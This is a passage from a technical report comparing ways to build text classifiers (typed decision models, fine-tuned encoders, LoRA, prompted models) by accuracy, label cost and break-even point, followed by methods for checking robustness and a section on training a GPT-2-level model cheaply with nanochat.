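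Jev's rivals include Clef from Cloudflare, GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI and Microsoft-Decision-1. Cloudflare and Microsoft both built theirs from Qwen language models. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) lists routing, classification and verification among the uses of Microsoft's model.

### Fine-tuned encoders against prompted models

Valdes Gonzalez compared three fine-tuned encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each prompted with and without examples. Macro-F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100, and costs are for running the models, in dollars per million requests.

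| Dataset | Training examples | Encoders, macro-F1 | Prompted models, macro-F1 | Encoders, cost | Prompted models, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 classes) | 25,000 | 92.7–94.8 | 96.1–96.5 | 12–33 | 843–2,120 |
| SST-2 (short review phrases, 2 classes) | 47,144 | 93.5–94.4 | 87.0–94.4 | 5–8 | 192–600 |
| AG News (news topics, 4 classes) | 120,000 | 94.1–94.6 | 87.9–91.4 | 6–10 | 276–1,272 |
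| DBPedia (types of subject, 14 classes) | 560,000 | up to 99.4 | up to 98.8 | 7–11 | 463–2,702 |

The prompted models won only on IMDB, where the best of them beat the best encoder by 1.6 points. On AG News they lost by at least 2.8 points, and their accuracy of 88% to 91% was also below fastText's 92.5% from 2016, though the test items were not exactly the same. They may have done worse on AG News because the boundary between topics such as business and technology depends on how the dataset's creators sorted the articles. An encoder can learn this from 120,000 examples, but a prompt that only names the topics doesn't describe it.

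Processing a million news items cost $5.73 with DistilBERT and $276 with GPT-4o. Valdes Gonzalez ran the encoders on two rented processor cores with 2 gigabytes of memory, which cost $53 per million seconds, and DistilBERT typically took 0.108 seconds per item. For GPT-4o, the prompt and the news item together averaged 106 tokens, at $2.50 per million tokens, and the answer was one token, at $10 per million.

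The encoder figure is for a server that is always busy, and it excludes training and labelling. At 20 seconds per label and $25 an hour, as assumed in the previous section, labelling the 120,000 AG News examples would take 667 hours and cost about $16,700. The comparison is therefore most relevant to a company that already has thousands of labelled texts.

Adding examples to the prompt had mixed results. On SST-2 it raised GPT-4o's score by 3.5 points and doubled the cost. On IMDB it raised the score by 0.05 points and nearly doubled the cost, and on AG News Claude's score fell by 0.8 points. The encoders weren't always faster. On IMDB, where the texts are long, RoBERTa typically took 622 milliseconds and GPT-4o took 345.

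OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with newer models, so a prompted model would probably score higher now. The prices date from 22 January 2026.

### Replacing published classifiers with Jev

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested Jev on a much wider range of tasks. They chose 24 papers from leading language-processing conferences. Each paper had its own method for picking a label, giving a score or ranking candidates. They replaced that method with Jev, kept the paper's test data and metric, and took the wording of the questions from the paper's instructions and definitions. The papers gave them 46 English test sets.

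With no labels, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets, counting scores up to half a point lower as matches. After allowing for sampling noise, Šuppa and Kopčan found Jev better on 8, worse on 30, and not clearly different on the other 8. On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the published score, and the median cost was $0.05 per 1,000 items.

Of the 46 published methods, 8 had not trained on the paper's labelled data, and Jev matched or beat all of them. It matched or beat only 4 of the 38 that had. Jev succeeded on 5 of the 6 test sets whose questions had two possible answers, but on none of the 5 with more than 300. Šuppa and Kopčan chose 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases, so Jev might succeed more often on everyday tasks.

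Switching to another vendor would not have helped much. For each model, Šuppa and Kopčan sorted the test sets into three groups, according to whether the model matched the published method, fell between it and an ordinary prompted model, or did worse than both. On the 45 test sets that all the vendors' models answered, Luna landed in the same group as Jev on 41, Clef on 39 and Microsoft-Decision-1 on 37.

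### Rules that the label name leaves out

Suppose the company treats every message from its largest customer as urgent, and its employees label the old messages accordingly. A model that gets only the word "urgent", and not those labels, will mark a routine question from that customer as normal.

Šuppa and Kopčan think unstated conventions like this are the most common reason for Jev's failures, and the main cause on 18 of the 34 test sets where it fell short. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, even though the name doesn't suggest it. Jev applied the label to 85 posts, and the annotators applied it to 150. Very long lists of possible answers were the main cause on another 4 test sets.

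This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the count suggests. A language model drafted the list of causes, and one of the researchers checked it and kept 27 of the 34. Šuppa and Kopčan also tested the explanation directly by adding statements of the conventions to Jev's questions. Scores rose by an average of 2.5 points, whereas a full search for better questions raised them by 14.4. Missing conventions are part of the problem, but most of the search's gain must have come from something else.

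Another possibility is that the models don't make full use of the definitions they get. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that deleting every definition from a request didn't change the accuracy of several open models. The definitions were adequate, since the models could use them to decide when the labels were just A and B. A company with an unusual meaning of "urgent" might therefore do better to put the rule in the option's name, such as "urgent or from a key account", than in a definition underneath.

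Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether its labels would be plain enough for Jev, so a company would have to find out by trying Jev on messages it has already labelled.

### What 500 labels add

Labels can teach a model the conventions without anyone having to write them down. Šuppa and Kopčan measured how much 500 training labels helped on 13 of the tasks where Jev had fallen short. They report the share of the gap closed:

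(new score − Jev's score without labels) ÷ (published score − Jev's score without labels)

One task asks whether a social media post supports, opposes or is neutral towards something. Jev scored 60.7 on it without labels, and the published method scored 81.2. LoRA fine-tuning reached 79.5, which closed 18.8 points of the 20.5-point gap, or 92%. The medians over the 13 tasks were as follows.

| Method | Gap closed | Cost of building | Tasks where it matched the published method |
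|---|---|---|---|
| Jev with adjusted class probabilities | 23% | $0.04 | 0 of 13 |
| Jev with optimised questions | 72% | $1.66 | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 0.37 GPU-hours | 3 of 13 |
| LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 1.03 GPU-hours | 6 of 13 |

To optimise the questions, a program asks Jev candidate questions about 400 labelled examples and fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the answers. A language model then gets the four best questions and the eight worst-classified examples, and writes 20 variants. After four rounds, the program keeps the combination of questions that does best on the validation set. The questions don't have to mention the label. For the company's mail, "Has something stopped working?" and "Does the writer give a deadline?" might separate the classes better than "Is this urgent?"

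Much of the difference between 72% and 59% comes from one task, in which the encoder's score varied between 23.1 and 41.5 depending on the random seed. When Šuppa and Kopčan left that task out, optimised questions and the encoder were within two points of each other on average, so the difference doesn't mean that optimised questions are better. LoRA's lead is better supported, though it rests on a single run per task. LoRA scored significantly higher than the best small model trained on the same labels on 9 of the 13 tasks and never significantly lower.

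The choice of tasks may also have biased the results. Šuppa and Kopčan developed their question search on eight of the 13 tasks, including the test data. But the other five, which they added by a fixed rule after finishing the search, gave nearly the same medians: 72% for optimised questions, 58% for encoders and 100% for LoRA.

Computing is a small part of these costs. At the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier in the report, LoRA training costs about $2 per task, far less than the labels. Adjusting Jev's class probabilities took 400 labels. Optimised questions, encoders and LoRA used 500 labels for training and another 376 to 1,000 for validation. The total of 876 to 1,500 labels would cost about $120 to $210 at the assumed wage. LoRA on a model of this size also requires an expensive graphics processor, since it used up to 56 gigabytes of memory.

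### How many labels it takes to overtake Jev

To see how the answer changes with the number of labels, Iqbal and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on training sets ranging from 100 labels to the full set, and compared each with Jev on the same test items. They count a classifier as overtaking Jev at the smallest number of labels where the whole 95% confidence interval for its lead is above zero. DeBERTa is a fine-tuned encoder, and the QLoRA models start from Qwen3.5-4B.

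| Dataset | Classes | Jev's macro-F1 | DeBERTa overtakes | QLoRA overtakes | TF-IDF overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 3 | 51.4 | 100–250 labels | by 100 | 500–1,000 |
| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 3 | 75.2 | 250–500 | by 100 | never |
| Question types (TREC-6) | 6 | 92.2 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 | never |
| Home-assistant requests (HWU64) | 64 | 90.8 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 | never |
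| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 150 | 97.8 | never clearly | 500–2,500, barely | never |

Jev does badly on hate speech, so it is easy to beat, and a classifier that beats it isn't necessarily good. Even DeBERTa scored only 70.3 when trained on all 15,330 examples. On CLINC150, Jev does so well that there is almost no room for improvement. DeBERTa scored 0.4 points higher when trained on all 14,939 examples, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from slightly below zero to 0.8.

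The number of classes also matters, because more classes leave fewer labels for each. A budget of 2,500 labels is 833 per class with three classes, but only 17 with 150. With 100 labels, 50 of the CLINC150 classes had no example, and DeBERTa was 76.3 points behind Jev. The QLoRA model was only 2.6 points behind, because it could already choose between options by their names before fine-tuning. The data don't show how much of the pattern is due to the number of classes and how much to Jev's accuracy, which also tends to be higher on tasks with more classes.

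For the CLINC150 result, Iqbal and colleagues divided the 150 classes into groups and offered each model only the 18 or 19 options in the group with the right answer. A real system would have to find the group itself. When they used a simple classifier to choose the group, it chose wrongly for 6.2% of the test items, and every model lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy on the two assistant datasets. Šuppa and Kopčan's test on data from the same source offered 76 options at once, and Jev scored 86.0 against 95.7 for the published trained method. Jev's advantage on such tasks may therefore be much smaller when nobody narrows down the options first.

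The training procedure probably didn't cause these results. Iqbal and colleagues first chose settings on a full validation set, which a company with 100 labels wouldn't have. When they repeated the experiment with the validation examples drawn from each label budget, DeBERTa and TF-IDF overtook Jev at the same points, but QLoRA only matched Jev on CLINC150 instead of overtaking it.

### Choosing a method

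The studies suggest the following starting points.

| Labels available | Up to about ten classes | Dozens of classes or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | Typed decision model | Typed decision model, after narrowing the options |
| 100–500 | LoRA, or optimised questions without a GPU | Typed decision model, with LoRA close behind |
| 500–2,500 | LoRA, or an encoder for high volumes | LoRA |
| More than 5,000 | Encoder | Encoder or LoRA |

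The table doesn't fit every task. If a typed decision model already gets 92% on a six-class task, as Jev did on question types, a few hundred labels may be more useful for testing it than for training a replacement. On all five of Šuppa and Kopčan's test sets with more than 300 classes, Jev was 18 to 35 points behind the published methods, so the table's first row hardly applies to such tasks. They need labelled data, and probably a lot of it.

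*Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for sorting text into dozens of classes without labelled examples. Once, before classification starts, a strong language model writes a definition and keywords for each class, and rules for telling similar classes apart. For each text, a search program then picks the most likely classes and the relevant rules, and a small language model chooses one of those classes. With Qwen3.5-4B as the small model, this method scored higher than the other methods tested on all four datasets, which had between 38 and 150 classes.

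Their method also has a fixed cost that the company pays once and a running cost that it pays for every text. The average cost per text is

fixed cost ÷ number of texts + running cost per text

so the fixed cost matters less and less as the number of texts grows. The same is true of a fine-tuned encoder, and this makes it possible to calculate when one pays for itself.

### When an encoder pays for itself

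Suppose that labelling and training cost $500. This would pay for 2,000 labels at the assumed wage, with about $220 left over for computing and a few hours of work. The encoder then runs at $6 per million items, about what DistilBERT cost on AG News. It becomes cheaper than a service after

fixed cost ÷ (service's price per million − encoder's price per million)

million items. Against the cheapest prompted model on AG News, at $276 per million, this is 500 ÷ 270, or about 1.9 million items. Against Jev at its median cost of $50 per million, it is 500 ÷ 44, or about 11 million.

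A company that gets 1,000 messages a day would take five years to reach 1.9 million and 31 years to reach 11 million. Jev would cost it about $18 a year. A platform that classifies a million posts a day would recover the cost of the encoder within two days or two weeks, depending on which service the encoder replaced.

The break-even points are sensitive to the assumptions. Including two days of an engineer's time at $800 a day would raise the fixed cost to $2,100 and the break-even points to about 8 million and 48 million items. The length of the requests matters even more. At Jev's list price, $50 per million items pays for about 1,200 tokens per item, enough for long texts or detailed instructions. A short message with a simple question might take 300 tokens and cost $12.60 per million, and the encoder would then need about 76 million items to break even.

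The calculation also treats the models as equally accurate, and errors can easily cost more than the service. On AG News, the best encoder made 33 fewer errors per thousand items than the best prompted model. If each error costs ten cents to correct, the difference is worth about $3,300 per million items, far more than either model costs to run. A company may therefore have good reason to train its own classifier even for a few messages, or to keep using a service even for many, if that option is more accurate on its texts.

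### Tables of data

Companies also need predictions from tables, such as which customers are likely to cancel, given their spending and how long they have been with the company. TabPFN and similar models, which are pre-trained on large numbers of synthetic tables, can make these predictions without further training. The model takes some labelled rows together with the new row and returns a probability for each class. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) used the TabLens benchmark to test whether language models could manage without the labelled rows. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 32 real tables, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 with no labelled rows and TabPFN-3 Plus scored 0.75 with 16, though another results table in the paper gives 0.72 and 0.73. On synthetic tables,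 GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 as the tables became more complex, and Grushina and colleagues recommend collecting labels once the data vary in more than about nine independent ways. Even the low scores may be too high, because the researchers subtracted any score below 0.5 from 1, and a company without labels wouldn't know to reverse the predictions. Language models did better when some columns contained free text, such as product reviews or job descriptions. On eight industrial tables of this kind, language models with no labelled rows beat TabPFN-3 Plus with 16.

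## Checking that a quickly built model is robust

The company's test messages came from the same inbox and months as its training messages, but next month's messages will be different. A model is robust if it still performs well when the data change. A builder can check this by first holding out data by time or source, then deleting or swapping suspicious words, changing the mix of classes, measuring calibration error, and finally looking for the users for whom the model performs worst.

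### What can go wrong

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three kinds. In label shift, the class frequencies change, for example when an outage makes far more messages urgent. In covariate shift, the texts change but the right label for any given text doesn't, for example when the company gains customers who write in a different style. In concept shift, the right label for a given text changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that once expressed dislike and became slang for something good. The builder may have to retrain the model on new labels to correct for concept shift.

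A test score can also mislead before anything has changed, because of shortcuts or leakage. A shortcut is a rule that works on the test data but fails elsewhere because it has little to do with the task. If one large customer sends most of the urgent messages, a model may learn that customer's name instead of what makes a message urgent. Leakage means that information about the test answers reaches the model during training. In the simplest case, which *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) mentions in its audit of a fake-news collection, the same text appears in both the training set and the test set.

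| Problem | What the builder sees |
|---|---|
| Changed class frequencies | Recall in each class holds steady, but the number of flagged messages and the share of flags that are right both change |
| Changed wording or source | More errors on newer messages, or on those from one source |
| Changed meaning of a label | Confident errors on messages that look like old ones |
| Shortcut | The score falls when one cue disappears |
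| Leakage | A very high test score that fresh messages don't reproduce |

### Holding out data by time or source

The builder first removes duplicate messages, then trains on the older ones, say from January to June, and tests on the newest, from July. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) points out that classifiers are trained on past data and used on future data, but evaluations rarely account for this. Data can change a lot over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that the content of a single web collection changed over the years about as much as two separate collections, DCLM and Nemotron, differed in 2013, though only half as much as another pair differed.

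Holding out a source means leaving all the data from one customer or inbox out of the training set. A random split can hide a model's reliance on features specific to its sources. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a pneumonia classifier trained on properties of X-ray files, such as their dimensions and compression, rather than the pixels. Its balanced accuracy (the average recall over the classes) was 0.992 within the training pool and 0.496 on the official test set, where guessing scores 0.5. Training images with different labels had evidently been stored or processed differently. If the two sets had been merged and split again at random, the same file properties would have predicted the labels in both new sets.

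A builder can look for leaks in the same way, by training a model on everything except the text. Iqbal and colleagues did this before comparing Jev with trained classifiers. They had considered offering each model the right answer together with the most similar classes. A classifier that saw only these options, not the message, picked the right answer for 97.6% of the examples in one dataset, against 5% by chance, so they switched to fixed groups of options.

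A model may score lower on data from a new source because the data have shifted from what it was trained on, or because they are harder to predict. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which presents a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, describes how to tell these causes apart. The builder trains two models on equally large training sets, only one of which includes data from the new source, and tests both on the remaining data from that source. If the model trained with data from the new source does much better, the shift lowered the other model's score. If both do badly, the new source is probably difficult for any model of that kind.

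New sources often have different class frequencies too. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) compares five collections of videos labelled for facial movements. One movement is present in 64.8% of one collection but 1.1% of another. Anyone testing a model on a new source should therefore check recall for each class as well as the overall score.

The drops can be serious. In *WILDS*, a model for finding tumours in images of tissue got 93.2% right on held-out images from the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% on images from another hospital. But Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops and left out others where real shifts did little damage, including Amazon reviews from different years and product categories. The benchmark is therefore good evidence of how bad shifts can be, but not of how often they are that bad.

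### Deleting or swapping suspect cues

Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, tested how much classifiers depend on a single group of words. They used 46,074 Reddit posts from forums on anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and suicidal thoughts, and labelled each post by its forum. In the anxiety forum, 69.3% of posts contained "anxiety" or a related word. They measured each model's F1 for the anxiety class on the original posts, then again after deleting the names of all four conditions, in 40 forms.

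| Model | Original posts | Names deleted | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF classifier | 0.781 | 0.632 | 15 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.824 | 0.694 | 13 |
| MentalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.831 | 0.702 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned with QLoRA | 0.812 | 0.559 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, zero-shot | 0.806 | 0.720 | 9 |

On the original posts, the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model looks slightly better than GPT-5.6 Luna. Without the names it is 16 points worse, and it finds only 42% of the anxiety posts. Huynh and Pham suggest that fine-tuning taught it to rely on the names, but the models also differ in size and family, so the experiment can't show that. GPT-5.6 Luna was tested on a sample of 5,000 posts and gave no valid label for about 15% of them, with or without the names.

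The drops may have another cause. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026), a paper on classifying encrypted internet traffic, warns that a model may do worse after a deletion because it relied on the deleted information, because the altered input no longer resembles its training data, or both. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse on all four classes, which fits either explanation. To tell them apart, a builder can fine-tune the same model again on posts without the names. If the new model does much better on the altered posts, they still contained useful evidence that the old one did not use.

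Whether "anxiety" is a shortcut is also debatable. Someone who writes about their anxiety probably belongs in the anxiety class, and 0.824 is the relevant score for a tool that sorts such posts. Huynh and Pham intend an early-warning tool for people who haven't yet named their condition, and 0.694 is a better estimate of how well that would work.

Swapping a cue changes the text less than deleting it. The dataset in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) has about 10,000 film reviews in three versions: one with the original actor's name, one with an actor associated with praise in the training data, and one with an actor associated with criticism. The correct label is the same for all three, so any change in the prediction comes from the name. The company could run the same test with its customers' names.

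### Changing the class mix

Suppose a filter catches 90% of complaints and wrongly flags 10% of other messages. After an outage, complaints rise from 10% to 40% of all messages, and the filter stays the same. The results per 1,000 messages are as follows.

| | Complaints are 10% | Complaints are 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints flagged | 90 | 360 |
| Other messages flagged | 90 | 60 |
| All flagged messages | 180 | 420 |
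| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 86% |
| Complaints missed | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The people who read flagged messages now have more than twice as many to read, and the filter misses four times as many complaints. Someone who tracks only accuracy won't notice either change. If a company instead tests the filter during an outage and then uses it in a quiet month, the share of flags that are right falls from 86% to 50%.

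The model's probabilities go out of date as well. If the messages within each class stay the same, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new share of complaints ÷ old share) ÷ (new share of other messages ÷ old share)

In the example, the last two factors are 4 and 0.67, so the odds rise sixfold. A message that had a 50% chance of being a complaint before the outage (odds of 1 to 1) now has an 86% chance (odds of 6 to 1).

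This check needs no new labels. The builder draws a new test set from the old one, with more complaints and fewer other messages, and computes the scores again. Iqbal and colleagues did this systematically on their five datasets by generating random class mixes centred on the training mix, then drawing test examples, with repeats, to match each mix. They tested Jev and DeBERTa, the fine-tuned encoder, on the same examples and used 50 mixes in the main comparison.

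### Measuring calibration error

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. Companies depend on calibration when they set confidence thresholds. Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank that passes a message to a person whenever the model is less than 90% confident, which works only if 90% confidence still corresponds to the same accuracy as when the bank chose the threshold.

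Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far off the probabilities are. The builder sorts the predictions into bins by the probability of the chosen label and adds up

ECE = Σ share of predictions in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 70% and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07. Iqbal and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width and found that Jev was overconfident on hate speech. Its confidence was at least 90% on 45.5% of the test examples, but only 67.4% of those answers were right.

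Changing the class mix made little difference to how Jev compared with DeBERTa. Over the 50 mixes, Jev's ECE rose significantly more than DeBERTa's only on financial sentiment, where the difference was 1.7 points. This result is doubtful because it depends on which mixes were drawn at random. Averaged over 2,000 mixes, the difference was 0.4 points on financial sentiment and at most 1 point on any dataset. The researchers had also used the financial test data while checking their code.

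The difference between the two models before any shift was much larger. Iqbal and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it accepted about 80% of validation examples. Among the accepted financial sentences in the test set, Jev was wrong on 20.5% and DeBERTa on 7.9%. The averages are also small, but some cases were much worse. On hate speech, one simulated mix raised Jev's error rate among accepted examples by 22 points.

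Iqbal and colleagues then tried to correct the probabilities without labels, using expectation–maximisation (EM). This method uses the model's average prediction on old messages as an estimate of the old class mix. It starts with an estimate of the new mix, adjusts every probability with the odds formula above, and averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better estimate. It repeats the adjusting and averaging until the estimate stops changing. On hate speech, EM lowered Jev's ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254.

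Recalibration with labels, followed by EM, brought it down to 0.071. Recalibration uses labelled validation examples to fit one number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, and another for each class that corrects a tendency to over- or underpredict it. Most of the improvement came from fixing errors that existed before the class mix changed. The hate-speech validation set had 1,921 labels, which would cost about $270 at the wage assumed earlier. A company with any labels to spare should probably use some of them for recalibration.

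These experiments changed only the class frequencies, which is the best case for EM. When the inputs themselves change, a threshold may protect the company less. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested image classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. As the images became more distorted, the classifiers became confidently wrong, so the cases they still answered were no longer just the easy ones.

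### Finding the worst-served group

A model with high average accuracy can still work poorly for some groups of users. In one *WILDS* dataset, DistilBERT labelled online comments as toxic or not with 92.2% accuracy on average, but 56.0% on the demographic group on which it did worst. In another, it predicted the star rating of Amazon reviews correctly 71.9% of the time on average, but 53.8% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile of accuracy. *WILDS* also tested three robust training methods. One of them, which minimises the error on the worst group, raised accuracy on the worst group in the toxicity dataset from 56.0% to 70.0%, but the three methods generally failed to help on the other datasets.

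The company can run this check by computing recall and precision separately for each large customer, language and product. Measurements on small groups are imprecise, since with 100 messages, a measured accuracy of 80% could be off by 8 points either way. If there are many such groups, a few will look bad by chance.

More training data doesn't always help the group a model does worst on. In Koh and colleagues' study of police stops in New York, a model had to predict from the records whether the person stopped was carrying a weapon. It did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though they made up more than 90% of the stops. Models trained specifically on those groups did no better, and Koh and colleagues suspect that biased policing made the records of their stops noisier.

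### Why every retrained model needs its own check

Two models with the same test score can fail in different ways. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights.

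The 100 models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. On the standard test, all scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. Their scores varied much more on tests designed to defeat shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if they share most of their words. A model's standard score was a poor predictor of how well it did on these tests.

D'Amour and colleagues found that models about equally good at judging sentence similarity differed in how strongly they relied on gender stereotypes. They measured whether each model treated "a doctor" as closer to "a man" or "a woman", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between these results and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. A model could therefore do the task well without relying strongly on the stereotype.

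A company that retrains its classifier every month can't assume that last month's checks still apply, even if the new test score is the same. Results on shifted data may vary less between training runs when the training data come from many sources. Koh and colleagues found an average standard deviation between runs of 2.6 points on shifted data, only slightly more than the 2.0 points on familiar data. They think this may be because most of their training sets covered several sources and they chose between versions using validation data from a different source.

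### Has pre-training narrowed the gap?

Some recent evidence suggests that bigger and better pre-trained models are more robust. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that recent language models handle shifts substantially better than encoders when judging whether one sentence follows from another. For images, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that current models stay fairly well calibrated on unusual pictures, while older networks become extremely overconfident.

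Fine-tuning can undo part of this benefit. In the sentence study, it improved results on familiar data but made them much worse on unfamiliar data. But in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), small language models trained on Italian medical tasks also improved on six datasets kept out of training, though much less than on familiar data. On those six datasets, they still did worse than a 32-billion-parameter model given only four examples in its prompt. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) cites some studies that found fine-tuned models generalise poorly and others that found they generalise well.

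The results are less encouraging outside language. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for predicting the properties of molecules, found that existing pre-training methods improved predictions for familiar kinds of molecule but not for unfamiliar ones. Pre-training did help when its task was closely related to the final one. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of 16 pre-trained encoders for satellite images, strong noise cut average accuracy to 0.29 or less.

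Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. If one model scores 80% on familiar data and 70% in use, and another scores 90% and 80%, both drop 10 points, but the second makes a third fewer errors in use. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found this pattern in models for tables of data. Models pre-trained on real tables performed best on both familiar and shifted data, but their performance didn't drop any less under shift than that of the others. Such a model helps a company that wants fewer errors, but the company still can't rely on the test score to predict how well the model will perform in use.

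Tests may also overstate how robust pre-trained models are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pre-training data, and *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) cites arguments that many tests on unfamiliar data are too weak for language models. Pre-training has probably made text classifiers better on new data in absolute terms, especially when the company doesn't fine-tune a small model heavily on one source. But the evidence that it has closed the gap between performance on familiar and new data is weak. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a switch to another language or to specialised jargon can still cause a sudden drop in performance.

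### What checking costs

One view is that pre-training has made robustness cheap, since a company can get it by choosing a good model. The opposite view is that building a model has become so cheap that checking it now costs more than building it. None of these studies compared the two costs, but the earlier cost assumptions allow a rough comparison.

Fine-tuning a language model with LoRA costs about $2 in computing and $120 to $210 in labels. Checking the model by deleting cues or changing the class mix costs less, because both checks reuse the labelled test set. Huynh and Pham say their deletion check takes one extra pass through the test data. Changing the class mix by resampling doesn't require another pass, because the builder can reuse saved predictions.

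The other checks need new labels. Labeling a thousand recent messages costs about $140. Rare classes cost more because someone has to read many messages to find a few examples. The earlier test had only 16 urgent messages, which left recall uncertain by about 22 points either way. Having 100 would reduce that to about 10 points, but only 44 in every thousand messages are urgent, so someone would have to read about 2,300 to find them. That would take 13 hours and cost about $320. The same messages could also be used to test the model on recent data and on the larger customer groups.

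On these figures, checking a small classifier costs more than building it, though neither costs much. For a typed decision model that the company uses without training, checking is almost the whole cost. Better pre-training doesn't remove this cost, because even if the model is robust, the company needs labelled messages to confirm it. The company also has to repeat some checks when the messages change or the provider replaces the model.

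Labels cost even more relative to computing when only specialists can supply them. If a doctor paid $100 an hour takes a minute to label each text, labeling 2,300 texts costs about $3,800, while the computing for a fine-tuning run still costs $2.

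## Training a GPT-2-level language model for under $100

Fine-tuning costs so little because someone else has already paid for pre-training. Pre-training a small language model has become cheap too. The best-documented example is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. According to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), GPT-2 was the first model that could do a broad range of new tasks from a prompt alone. Training its largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, cost about $43,000. In January 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a slightly better model for about $73 (*Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, 2026). He used nanochat, his free program for building a small chatbot from scratch.

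### The CORE score

Karpathy compares the two models by their CORE score, which comes from the DataComp-LM project and averages 22 tests of a base model, including school science questions. A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so CORE first rescales the accuracy on each test:

rescaled score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) ÷ (1 − accuracy from guessing)

If a test has four options per question, guessing gets 25% right. A model that gets 44% right scores (0.44 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 0.25. GPT-2's CORE score is 0.2565, about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect result.

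The score varies between training runs, even with the same program and settings. In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a record of the fastest runs to beat GPT-2, Karpathy reports training one model seven times, with scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three were below GPT-2's score. Karpathy accepted the record because the average was 0.2571. That is only 0.0006 above GPT-2's score, and the uncertainty in the average is about 0.002, so the method may not really have matched GPT-2. The next record beat GPT-2 by a much wider margin, averaging 0.2690 over five runs.

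### The steps of a run

A user rents a computer with eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors for about $24 an hour and starts a single script. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) describes the files and settings involved.

The script first trains a tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens. The tokeniser starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often, so "t" and "h" become "th", and later "th" and "e" become "the". Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The script also downloads web text that others have collected and filtered.

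The next step is pre-training. The user sets the number of layers, and the program calculates the other settings from it. A 24-layer model, for example, uses vectors of 24 × 64 = 1,536 numbers. The program also decides how much text to use. For nanochat, about 10.5 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of computing. GPT-2's score falls between those of 24-layer and 26-layer models trained at that ratio, so Karpathy trains either a 24-layer model on slightly more text than that ratio gives or a 26-layer model on slightly less.

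For post-training, the script fine-tunes the base model on conversations, multiple-choice questions, school maths problems and spelling exercises. Users can add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The script then evaluates the model, and they can talk to it in a web browser.

The leaderboard counts only pre-training time, not evaluation, the tokeniser or chat training, so the full bill is somewhat higher than the published price. A single H100 gives nearly the same result as eight, but takes eight times as long.

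### From $43,000 to $40

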